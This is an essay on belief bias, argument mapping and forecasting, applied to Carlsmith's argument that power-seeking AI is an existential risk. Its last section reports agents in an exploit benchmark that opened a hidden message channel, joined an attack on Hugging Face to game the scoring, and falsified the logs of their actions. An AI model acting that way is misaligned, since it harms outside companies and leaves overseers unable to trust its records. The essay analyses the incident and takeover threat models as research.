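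Another difficulty is that few flaws are as decisive as the one Cebes found. Nearly every study of murder rates has some weakness. A supporter of the death penalty may correctly object that neighbouring states differ in other ways, but this objection applies equally to a study of neighbouring states that found deterrence. A real flaw in the unwelcome study therefore doesn't show that it is worse than the welcome one, and the reader has to check both for the same flaw to find out.

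Critics can also question whether ignorance excuses people as easily as Kelly suggests. McWilliams (2021), in *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, examines Kelly's verdict on whether polarized beliefs remain justified. That verdict relies on evidentialism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on the person's evidence. On that view, someone who has never heard of selective scrutiny can hold a justified belief based on lopsided evidence. Kelly admits that many people, himself included, feel unsure about this. He suggests they are unsure because the bias comes from the person's own thinking, unlike the bias of Leopold's informant.

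Benoît and Dubra (2016), however, argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people can polarize even when they evaluate the same evidence without bias. If two people hear the same witness, and one has good reason to think he is honest while the other has good reason to think he usually lies, his testimony should move them in opposite directions. The results of Lord and colleagues therefore cannot by themselves prove that the students were irrational, even if their attitudes did polarize as much as they reported.

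### Ten arguments on each side

Honest checking can mislead, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reader meets ten arguments for a view they hold and ten against it. All twenty look equally strong, but half of each ten are flawed. The flawed arguments give no support. The others give some support but are not proofs, since two opposite conclusions cannot both follow from true premises. The reader checks only the arguments against their view. They find 80 per cent of the flaws in any arguments they check and never see a flaw that isn't there.

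| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Flawed arguments | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws the reader finds | 0 | 4 |
| Arguments still standing | 10 | 6 |
| Good arguments among those still standing | 5 | 5 |

The reader now counts ten arguments to six in favour of the original view, although the two sides began with the same number of arguments and still have the same number of good ones. Every rejection was correct, but the reader mistakenly counts unchecked arguments as if they had passed a check.

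The reader can correct the tally by weighting each argument by the probability that it is good. Each of the ten unchecked welcome arguments has a probability of 0.5, so together they count as 5. Of the six unwelcome arguments that passed the check, five are good, so each has a probability of 5/6 and together they also count as 5. The reader still learns from the checking which four arguments to ignore, without becoming more confident in the original view.

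Real readers don't know in advance that half of the arguments are flawed, but they can estimate the proportion. Someone who found flaws in four of ten unwelcome arguments, and who usually catches 80 per cent of flawed arguments, should infer that about five were flawed. Without independent grounds for thinking that welcome arguments are better, they should assume a similar rate among those. They will be tempted to assume a lower rate, which would bring the bias back, so checking a few welcome arguments is safer than relying on an assumption.

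Splitting the effort would also have worked. If the reader had checked five arguments on each side, they would on average have found two flaws on each, as many in total as from checking ten unwelcome arguments. The simple count would then have been even, at eight against eight.

Checking unwelcome arguments harder is more efficient if they really are worse. If 80 per cent of unwelcome arguments and 20 per cent of welcome ones are flawed, and a check catches 80 per cent of flaws, ten checks on each side will find an average of 6.4 flaws among the unwelcome arguments and 1.6 among the welcome ones. A reader who expects this has a good reason to start with the unwelcome arguments. But if the reader finds only four flaws in ten of them, instead of six or seven, that is some reason to trust unwelcome arguments more than before.

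### Whether participants in the experiments are irrational

If it can be reasonable to check an argument less carefully when its conclusion is believable, perhaps people who accept the roses argument are not being irrational. Several psychologists and philosophers have defended them, on different grounds.

Henle (1962), in *On the Relation Between Logic and Thinking*, argued that many apparent errors come from people who have not accepted the logical task. In one of her problems, a woman says that it is important to talk about things on our minds, that household problems are on our minds, and that it is therefore important to talk about them. Some of her graduate students judged whether the statements were true instead of whether the conclusion followed. Others changed a premise or added one, then reasoned correctly from what they had. On Henle's account, these students were answering a different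 question, so we can learn little about their logic from their answers.

The third of the 1983 experiments was partly a reply to her. It used stricter instructions, and belief still had a large effect. The students had not ignored the task, since they accepted twice as many valid arguments as invalid ones. If only some of them had tried to judge validity, the others should have sided with belief each time, but students' answers to one problem barely predicted their answers to the next.

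Henle's defenders can still say that people only sometimes stick to the task, or that the instructions were less clear than the experimenters thought. Macchi and colleagues' results with differently worded questions give that reply some support. But people would still have a problem, because the reply explains the bias as a failure to keep to the question of validity when asked to.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a more sweeping defence in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). He argued that the standards of good reasoning ultimately come from ordinary people's considered intuitions about which inferences are acceptable, much as the grammar of a language comes from its speakers. He concluded that people's underlying competence cannot fall short of those standards, and that experiments can reveal only slips in performance, a lack of education, or a standard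 that the experimenter has misapplied.

Even if Cohen is right, people's answers in the belief bias experiments can be wrong, because a slip is still a mistake. He defends people's basic capacity to reason, and there is some evidence for it, since many people see the flaw in the roses argument when asked a more precise question. Ghasemi and colleagues' first experiment is harder to reconcile with his view, because the students did little better than guessing on fallacies that a lesson had just explained to them. Cohen could attribute this to a lack of education, but his claim about competence predicts less with each error he explains that way.

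Evans and Over (1996), in *Rationality and Reasoning*, distinguished two senses of "rational". People are rational in the first sense if they think in ways that generally achieve their goals, and in the second if they have reasons that conform to a normative theory such as logic. Someone who rarely questions arguments for things they already know saves time and usually loses nothing, which is rational in the first sense. If they call an invalid argument valid, they are irrational in the second sense. The distinction leaves open how well the habit serves people's goals, which will vary. Accepting a bad argument that roses are flowers does no harm, but accepting one for a disputed belief can make a person more confident in that belief than they should be.

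In *Bayesian Rationality* (2007), Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater question whether logical validity is the right standard for everyday reasoning. They argue that such reasoning is about what is probable, because new information can overturn almost any ordinary conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety can fly, then withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is an ostrich. An extra premise cannot make a valid argument invalid. On this view, people in laboratory experiments reason in a way that suits an uncertain world, and psychologists judge them by a standard designed for a different kind of reasoning.

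This plausibly explains why people use background knowledge when nobody has told them not to, but it does not make their answers correct. Probability theory also distinguishes how likely a conclusion is from how much an argument adds to its likelihood. People are already almost certain that roses are flowers, so the premises about petals can add next to nothing. A good probabilistic reasoner would believe the conclusion and still notice that the argument adds little support for it.

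## Argument mapping as a way to separate structure from belief

An argument map is a diagram that shows which claims an author offers as reasons for others, and where each objection applies. When an argument is written in prose, a reader who dislikes the conclusion can dismiss the whole argument without saying which part is wrong. A map breaks the argument into premises and steps, so the reader has to say which one is wrong.

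### Building a map

In *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder use the kind of argument that might appear in a letter to a newspaper: dogs fetch balls and cats don't, so people can play with dogs, but they can't play with cats because cats are too stuck up, and therefore dogs make better pets.

The mapper starts by numbering the claims, ignoring questions and filler, then finds the conclusion by asking what the writer's point is and puts it at the top. Each box holds one complete statement that could be true or false, and words such as "because" and "so" become lines between the boxes. Davies and colleagues, for example, merge two remarks about playing because both make the same point.

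The next step is to separate premises that work only together from reasons that stand alone. Suppose someone argues that a couple should go to Rome because it is beautiful and because they need to see relatives who live there. Rome's beauty is a separate reason, which would still hold if the relatives moved away. But the couple's need to see their relatives supports going to Rome only if the relatives are there, so those two claims belong together.

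Most arguments also have unstated premises, and Davies and colleagues give two rules for finding them. Under the "Rabbit Rule", every important term in the conclusion must appear in a premise, so that no term is pulled out of a hat. Under the "Holding Hands Rule", any term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must appear in another premise. The letter's conclusion is that dogs make better pets, but none of its premises is about what makes a pet better, so a premise is missing. Here is one way to complete the map, with unstated premises in square brackets. Claims at the same level jointly support the claim above them.

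- Dogs make better pets than cats.
  - People can play with dogs but not with cats.
    - Dogs fetch balls and cats do not.
    - [People can play with an animal if it fetches balls, and only then.]
  - [An animal that people can play with makes a better pet than one they cannot.]

The two rules help find missing premises but don't test validity. The invalid argument about roses passes both. Its conclusion mentions roses and flowers, which each appear in a premise, and the remaining term, having petals, appears in both premises. The mapper still has to look for a counterexample. Davies and colleagues warn that mapping software does not check whether arguments are valid.

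### Where an objection belongs

Suppose a cat owner reads the letter and says, "That doesn't follow." The owner is right about the letter as written, because there are other ways to play with an animal than throwing a ball. But in the completed map both steps are valid, so the owner has to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. The owner can easily reject the premise about fetching balls, because cats chase string. Davies and colleagues question the other unstated premise, because some people, such as the elderly, prefer a docile pet.

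An objection to a step has to describe how its premises could be true and its conclusion false. "Cats make better pets" does not do this or dispute any particular premise, so it can only go next to the conclusion on the map, as a separate reason to doubt it. If the cat owner has no other objection, they can see from the map that they have not yet found a fault in the argument. A dog owner who likes the conclusion has to look at the same premises, and may decide that dogs are better for a reason the argument doesn't give.

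A mapper can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". A completed map therefore shows what the writer would have to assume, and the mapper should also record what the writer actually said.

Even experienced mappers can confuse a doubtful premise with a bad inference. Davies and colleagues discuss an advertisement with two premises, that bigger burgers are better and that a certain chain's burgers are bigger. They add the unstated conclusion that the chain's burgers are better, and call the argument a non sequitur, meaning that the conclusion doesn't follow. On a plain reading it does follow, and the weak point is the premise that bigger burgers are better.

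### Judging the steps first and the conclusion last

A reader can keep belief out for as long as possible by judging every step first, then assigning credences to the premises, and only then considering how plausible the conclusion is. To judge a step, the reader supposes its premises are true and looks for a way its conclusion could still be false. Whether cats really can't fetch is irrelevant at this stage.

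Maps usually have the conclusion at the top, where readers are likely to see it first. In the experiment by Lambell, Evans and Handley, people who saw the conclusion first were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. It therefore makes sense to start at the bottom of the map and cover the main conclusion until the last step.

In the second stage, the reader assigns a credence to each premise with no support below it. For the letter, these might be 0.95 that dogs fetch balls and cats do not, 0.2 that people can play with all and only the animals that fetch, and 0.7 that playful animals make better pets. Under Adams's rule, the improbabilities of the premises add up to 0.05 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.15. Because this exceeds 1, the argument sets no minimum credence for its conclusion, and the cat owner can keep rejecting it.

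With credences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 in the premises, a reader would need a credence of at least 0.75 in the conclusion. A reader who found it less plausible than that could not just say that it doesn't follow, because they would have already checked the steps.

This order is a reasonable precaution, but no experiment seems to have tested it. Lambell and colleagues found no reduction in belief bias when people read the premises first, so the order alone may achieve little. Any benefit would probably come from answering each question separately and recording the answer before moving on.

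### What mapping courses achieve

Most of the evidence on argument mapping comes from university courses. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), van Gelder combined 26 studies that tested students' critical thinking before and after a one-semester course. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, and 0.85 in the 15 studies of courses that used mapping most intensively. For comparison, he cites gains of about 0.11 from an ordinary semester at university and 0.34 from critical thinking courses in general.

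The analysis included no control groups, many of the studies were unpublished, and van Gelder, who had helped to develop mapping software, described the results as work in progress. The comparison with other courses may also slightly overstate mapping's advantage, because studies that test a single group before and after tend to find larger effects. In a later meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, summarised in Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), the average effect of teaching critical thinking was 0.39 in studies of that kind and 0.30 in randomised experiments. The effect of mapping courses exceeds the 0.39 average by about 0.3 overall, and by a little under 0.5 for the intensive courses.

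The measured effect of argument mapping depends on the choice of test. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* that most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which they consider unreliable. In some other mapping studies, students took both that test and the logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and the effects were a third as large on the LSAT.

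Cullen and colleagues used the LSAT questions to assess their own 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took it, in groups of 15. They spent at least ten hours a week, including homework, mapping passages from philosophy papers, and received detailed feedback. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, most of whom had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place.

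Over the semester, seminar students improved by an average of 2.6 questions and the comparison group by 0.5. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. Seminar students started with slightly lower scores, which left them more room to improve. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions.

A grader who did not know which group each student belonged to rated essays by 15 seminar students higher than 44 from a philosophy lecture course. On a nine-point scale for understanding the arguments, the seminar essays averaged 7.5 and the lecture-course essays 5.8.

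The students were not assigned to the groups at random, so the seminar may have attracted people who were more motivated or more likely to improve anyway. Recruiting comparison students who had wanted a place reduces this problem but does not remove it. The comparison group also had no special training in analysing arguments, so the seminar students may have improved because of the practice and feedback, and might have done as well by writing out the arguments in prose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

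More recent research has not settled the matter. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education and described robust evidence as scarce. It classified 34 of the studies as quasi-experimental, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

### Effects on prior beliefs

None of the studies of these courses measured belief bias, and no other study of argument mapping seems to have done so. A higher LSAT score doesn't show that students have less belief bias, because Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens found that students can learn to reject a fallacy and still be swayed by how believable a conclusion is.

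The closest evidence comes from a pilot study by Cullen and Sharma, *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*. They gave online participants an argument for building a wall along the southern border of the United States, either in prose or as a map. When the argument was in prose, opponents of the wall rated it less intelligent than supporters did. When it was a map, prior attitudes did not predict ratings, and opponents rated the argument considerably higher than opponents did in prose.

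To check whether people were just impressed by diagrams, the researchers rearranged the claims so that the map no longer contained an argument. Opponents and supporters then differed again, with average ratings of 3.6 and 4.8, which suggests that the structure of the original map mattered. But ratings of the jumbled map did not differ significantly from ratings of the prose argument, so "intelligence" may be a poor measure of how well people followed the reasoning.

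The pilot used a single argument and did not include a bad argument, properly mapped, for comparison. We therefore can't tell whether opponents understood the argument better or the map made them more generous to any argument.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the diagram by randomly assigning 204 people to read a language model's reasoning either as text or as an argument map with the same content. Participants answered a problem, read the reasoning and could then change their answer. In 5 of the 15 problems, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

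On verbal logic puzzles, people who saw maps were 14 percentage points less likely to follow the model's wrong reasoning, and 20 points less likely on the hard puzzles. Some of this may have been general caution, because the proportion of hard puzzles on which people correctly accepted or rejected the model's answer rose by only about 6 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = .064). On visual puzzles about patterns of shapes, maps made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. People preferred the less useful format for both kinds of puzzle, finding maps more satisfying for visual puzzles and less satisfying for verbal ones.

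This is evidence that a map can expose bad verbal reasoning, at least to people who have just had a short tutorial. But participants had no prior beliefs about the answers to the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether maps help people set such beliefs aside.

### How maps can mislead

The mapper's beliefs can influence what goes into the boxes. Davies and colleagues leave the remark that cats are "too stuck up" out of their list of claims, although the writer apparently meant it as the reason people can't play with cats. If the map included it, the letter would not need the implausible premise that people can play only with animals that fetch balls. A cat owner might choose the version with the weakest premise without noticing that a fairer one was available. One precaution is to ask somebody who accepts the conclusion to check the map.

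Newer software uses language models to make some of these choices. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system that automatically reconstructs arguments. Training other models on its reconstructions improved their performance on seven critical thinking tasks, but this does not show that the maps would help human readers. *IntelliProof* (2025) describes a tool that turns an essay into a graph and rates the links between claims, and users can override the ratings. In *GroundWork* (2026), a model proposes parts of an argument and human experts decide which to accept. Human checks are sensible because language models can show belief bias too, but a user who likes the conclusion may still approve a doubtful premise that the model suggests.

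Maps also handle accumulated evidence poorly. The earlier example argued that a hundred years without snow on June 1st is a reason to expect none this year. To make this argument valid, a mapper might add the premise that whatever has not happened in a hundred years will not happen this year. That premise is false, so a reader could reject a reasonable argument because of something the mapper added. It is better to leave the step as it is and judge how strongly the original premise supports the conclusion.

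Even when each reason has its own place on the map, the layout does not show how strongly the reasons support the conclusion together. Suppose two newspaper reports would each, on its own, triple the odds that a claim is true. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 should rise to 0.75 after the first report and, if the reports are independent, to 0.9 after the second. If the second report was copied from the first, the credence should stay at 0.75. Both cases could produce the same map, with two reasons side by side. In the software that Cullen and colleagues used, thicker lines can represent stronger evidence, but someone still has to work out whether the reasons overlap.

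A neat diagram can make a weak argument look rigorous. Wang and colleagues checked 180 maps produced by their system and found structural faults in only five, although 60 of the maps contained arguments for wrong answers. The mistakes were mostly in the text in the boxes and in the model's inferences from it.

Layout can also sway opinions directly. Van Amelsvoort and Schilperoord (2018), in *How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions*, found that people tended to favour the side of a diagram with more or larger boxes. When the diagrams contained real arguments, content mattered a great deal, but the number of boxes still had an effect. This is a particular problem when premises support a conclusion only together, because each extra premise looks like more support but is another way for the argument to fail.

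## Applying the distinction to arguments about AI catastrophe

Numbered premises make it easier for readers to tell whether they doubt a premise or an inference, but authors who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe seldom number theirs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is an exception. It sets out six premises and gives a probability for each. Carlsmith was working at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation concerned about this risk. His figures predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest, but reviewers and forecasters have since assigned their own probabilities to the same premises.

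### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would let them do. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power helps with many objectives, so he thinks such systems would by default have an incentive to seek it. If their objectives were not what people intended, they would resist correction, unlike a leaking nuclear plant.

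Here are the premises, slightly simplified, with Carlsmith's original probabilities in per cent. Each probability after the first is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65 |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80 |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40 |
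| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65 |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40 |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95 |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had. If all six premises are true, a catastrophe of this kind happens, so the argument is valid. The probability that they are all true is:

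0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Multiplying the figures is correct even though the premises are not independent, because each figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true. A reader cannot consistently accept all six figures and reject the 5 per cent. A critic has to dispute at least one figure, argue that the list leaves out other routes to catastrophe, or explain how splitting the question into stages distorted the answers.

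Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. That claim isn't limited to power-seeking or to the years before 2070, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

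### Where the estimates differ

Twelve people allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their reviews of the report in a standard format. Five gave a higher overall probability than Carlsmith's 5 per cent, and seven gave a lower one. The highest was over 77 per cent, from Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger, published in 2025. The lowest was 0.00002 per cent (about one in five million), from the philosopher David Thorstad.

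The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports their final medians. This table compares them with his own figures, Thorstad's, and those of another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, all in per cent:

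| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65 | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40 | 58 | 0.1 | 75 |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65 | 25 | 30 | 90 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40 | 5 | 0.5 | 95 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95 | 40 | 98 | 98 |
| Overall | 5 | 1 | 0.00002 | 65 |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises, taken together, were more likely than Carlsmith did. The product of their medians for those three is 42 per cent, twice his 21 per cent. But they were less worried than he was about what would happen after people had built such systems, especially about premise 5, to which they gave an eighth of his probability.

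The forecasters gave premise 6 a probability of 40 per cent, and Carlsmith gave it 95. He regards it as largely an ethical question, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Some individual answers were so low (one was 0.1 per cent) that people may also have read the question differently.

Thorstad and Kokotajlo agree almost exactly on the first and last premises. Most of the difference between their totals comes from premises 3 and 5, where Kokotajlo's figures are 750 and 190 times as high as Thorstad's. So they would gain little by arguing about how soon APS systems will arrive.

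### Omitted routes and too many stages

The product of the six figures is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases such as APS systems deployed by accident and systems that seek power without all three properties. He leaves out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, which others consider just as serious. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the total risk from advanced AI at about 12 per cent and attributes half of it to routes other than loss of control.

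Kokotajlo's overall figure is 65 per cent, though his probabilities for the six premises multiply to only 44 per cent. Other routes to catastrophe may also explain the difference. But he and Soares had another worry, that dividing an argument into stages makes its conclusion look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can give too low a result because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. Suppose that six premises each deserve 99 per cent, but a forecaster never goes above 90 per cent for anything about the future. The product should be 94 per cent, but the forecaster gets 53 per cent.

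Forecasters may also fail to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the probability of a later one. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will be careless with AI. If they are careless, a huge failure has a probability of 90 per cent, and so does a botched response to it. If they are careful, each has a probability of 10 per cent. A forecaster who considers the two separately will give each a probability of 50 per cent and multiply them to get 25 per cent. But a huge failure would be strong evidence of carelessness, so the probability of a botched response after one is 82 per cent, and the probability of both is 41 per cent.

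Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their totals suffered from this problem. Their median for the whole argument was 1 per cent, while their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent. This gap could be a sign of the problem, but it could also arise if each forecaster's total equalled the product of their own premises. Suppose three forecasters give a pair of premises 90 and 20 per cent, 20 and 90, and 20 and 20. The median for each premise is 20, which gives a product of 4 per cent, but the median total is 18. In the superforecasters' first round, in September 2022, the gap went the other way, with the medians multiplying to about 0.9 per cent and a median total of 0.3.

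Individual answers are more informative. One superforecaster in that first round gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4 per cent, but an overall estimate of 15 per cent. Perhaps this person was counting other routes to catastrophe, or trusted a direct judgement more than the arithmetic.

Dividing an argument into stages can also exaggerate a danger. Soares thought survival, not catastrophe, was the outcome that required many things to go right, and Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in his review. If survival needs four things, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability of survival is only 41 per cent. Neither way of dividing the question is neutral, and neither is putting everything into a single premise, which, as Carlsmith points out, can hide how many things have to happen.

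A forecaster can at least try several versions of an argument and see whether they agree. Carlsmith rewrote his with three premises (65, 35 and 20 per cent) and got about 5 per cent again. He also restated it as an argument that people would avoid the catastrophe, which gave 95 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

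A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that its 5 per cent estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2070 means 95 per cent confidence that none will happen, which seemed too high. The two statements are equivalent, so anyone who accepts the first but finds the second overconfident has not yet settled on a probability.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose a reader objects that the conclusion can't follow because machines taking power from humanity is science fiction. The objection shows belief bias, because the six premises do guarantee the conclusion.

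None of the twelve reviewers' main objections takes this form. The reviewers dispute premises, definitions and the way Carlsmith framed the question. But a person could decide that the conclusion is absurd and then choose low probabilities for the six premises to match, and a reader could not tell this from the probabilities alone.

Lowering the probability of a premise because the conclusion seems too implausible is a Moorean shift, which is legitimate. Carlsmith did this himself. The whole picture seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong, so he tried to allow for this in his probabilities, though only hazily. He also reports that the superforecasters' low estimates made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, although their written arguments had not moved him much.

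A vague change to the premises is hard to check because it can hide what the reader has given up. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's original figures but is sure that the overall probability can't be more than 1 per cent. They could lower the probability of premise 3 from 40 to 8 per cent and leave the rest alone, or lower all six probabilities by about a quarter. The second option, though it sounds milder, reduces the probability of strong incentives to build these systems from 80 to 61 per cent. The reader should then use that lower figure elsewhere, such as when deciding whether to invest in AI companies.

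A better response is to give a reason for doubting a specific premise. One reviewer compared a misaligned AI to China, which the reviewer described as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Competition with other countries keeps China in check, and might do the same for an AI. This is a reason to assign premise 5 a lower probability, but not a conclusive one, because copies of an AI system may be able to coordinate much better than groups of humans, as Carlsmith notes.

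People who already expect a catastrophe can show the same bias in reverse, by accepting a loose argument because they agree with its conclusion. One popular argument starts from the fact that humans control the fate of chimpanzees. This is supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so agents more intelligent than humans would control our fate.

Carlsmith shares the worry but calls this argument "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will be able to control much of how they build AI. The mouse example is a counterexample to this argument, as the cats and dogs were to the roses argument.

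Carlsmith also warns that he talks about AI risk mostly with people who worry about it. One precaution is to write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report in the *Alignment Newsletter*, chose his own figures without looking at Carlsmith's. They came to 3 per cent, which he then thought should be nearer 4. His result is still not independent of Carlsmith's, because he used the same six premises.

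The remaining response is to find a real gap, as Thorstad (2026) claims to do in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as power. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe rests on a strong version of this idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version.

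It is hard to deny the weak claim that more power would help with most goals, and easy to slide from there to the strong claim that a system with some goal will try to get power over humans. The strong claim doesn't follow, since the attempt might be too risky or the goal might need very little power. If an author concludes from the weak claim that AI systems will try to disempower humanity, there is a gap in the reasoning. Stating the strong claim as a premise closes the gap, but the premise then needs support. Thorstad's objection applies in both cases. Answering it requires a better defence of the strong claim, and repeating that the danger is serious doesn't provide one.

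Vague terms can also leave gaps in an argument. One superforecaster gave a separate set of forecasts for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". If a reader used one definition for premise 1 and the other for premise 3, the two figures would be about different systems, and multiplying them would be a mistake. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument using somewhat different claims. One is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This knowledge is easier to test for than strategic awareness in general.

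### Bringing the two sides together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about threats to humanity. Arguing apparently didn't reduce the disagreement, but it is unclear how much they argued. One participant commented on Carlsmith's post that their own group had hardly argued at all.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the outcome. The 22 participants were domain experts and generalist forecasters, some concerned about the risk from AI over the next century and others sceptical. Part of their job was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds.

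The two sides were about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of an existential catastrophe, and neither moved far towards the other. Resolving even one of the best short-term cruxes they found would be expected to close only about one of those points. Most of the disagreement therefore did not depend on anything the participants expected to learn in the next few years. A journal version of the study appeared in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

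The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. Perhaps the two sides disagree mainly about how fast things will happen. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument partly fit this pattern, because they put the risk at 1 per cent by 2070 but 6 per cent by 2200 if human-level AI arrives by 2070. However, the 1,000-year question covered a wider range of harms than existential catastrophe, so some of the agreement may come from the wording.

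This persistent disagreement is not evidence of belief bias. The collaboration and the reviews collected probabilities, so they can't show whether anyone misjudged an argument's validity.

Researchers could test for belief bias directly by repeating the experiments on political arguments, this time using arguments about AI risk and recruiting both people who are concerned about that risk and people who are sceptical of it. They would also need to measure how plausible each group found the premises, because "AI systems will seek power" is a much more contentious premise than "all arns are colourful".

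### A new piece of evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

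The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed.

This bears most directly on premise 3, which concerns how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. Suppose a reader thinks such an incident was twice as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, Carlsmith's estimate for that premise rises from 40 to 57 per cent, and his total rises from 5 to about 7 per cent. The superforecasters' figure for the premise rises from 58 to 73 per cent, but the product of their medians rises only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, because they doubted the later premises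 much more. The same evidence can therefore raise both estimates and leave them nearly as far apart as before.

The incident might also affect premise 4. Carlsmith expected warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people to the danger, and thought they might lead to new laws and safety standards. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. If a reader expects it to prompt a strong response, and so lowers the probability of premise 4 from 65 to 50 per cent, the total falls back from 7 to below 6 per cent. Kokotajlo and Soares both doubted in their reviews that people would respond well to warning shots, so they would have less reason to make that change.

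A comment on Cotra's post suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. This is almost exactly the weak version of instrumental convergence, so the two explanations are compatible. But it doesn't establish the strong version that Thorstad thinks the argument requires. The agents broke into another company's systems to pass a test, which is very different from trying to disempower humanity.

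METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked records of a small part of the activity, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks such investigations should answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular features of their training caused the behaviour. If OpenAI could trace the behaviour to one mistake in training and remove it, the incident would support premise 3 much less than if similar behaviour returned after every fix.
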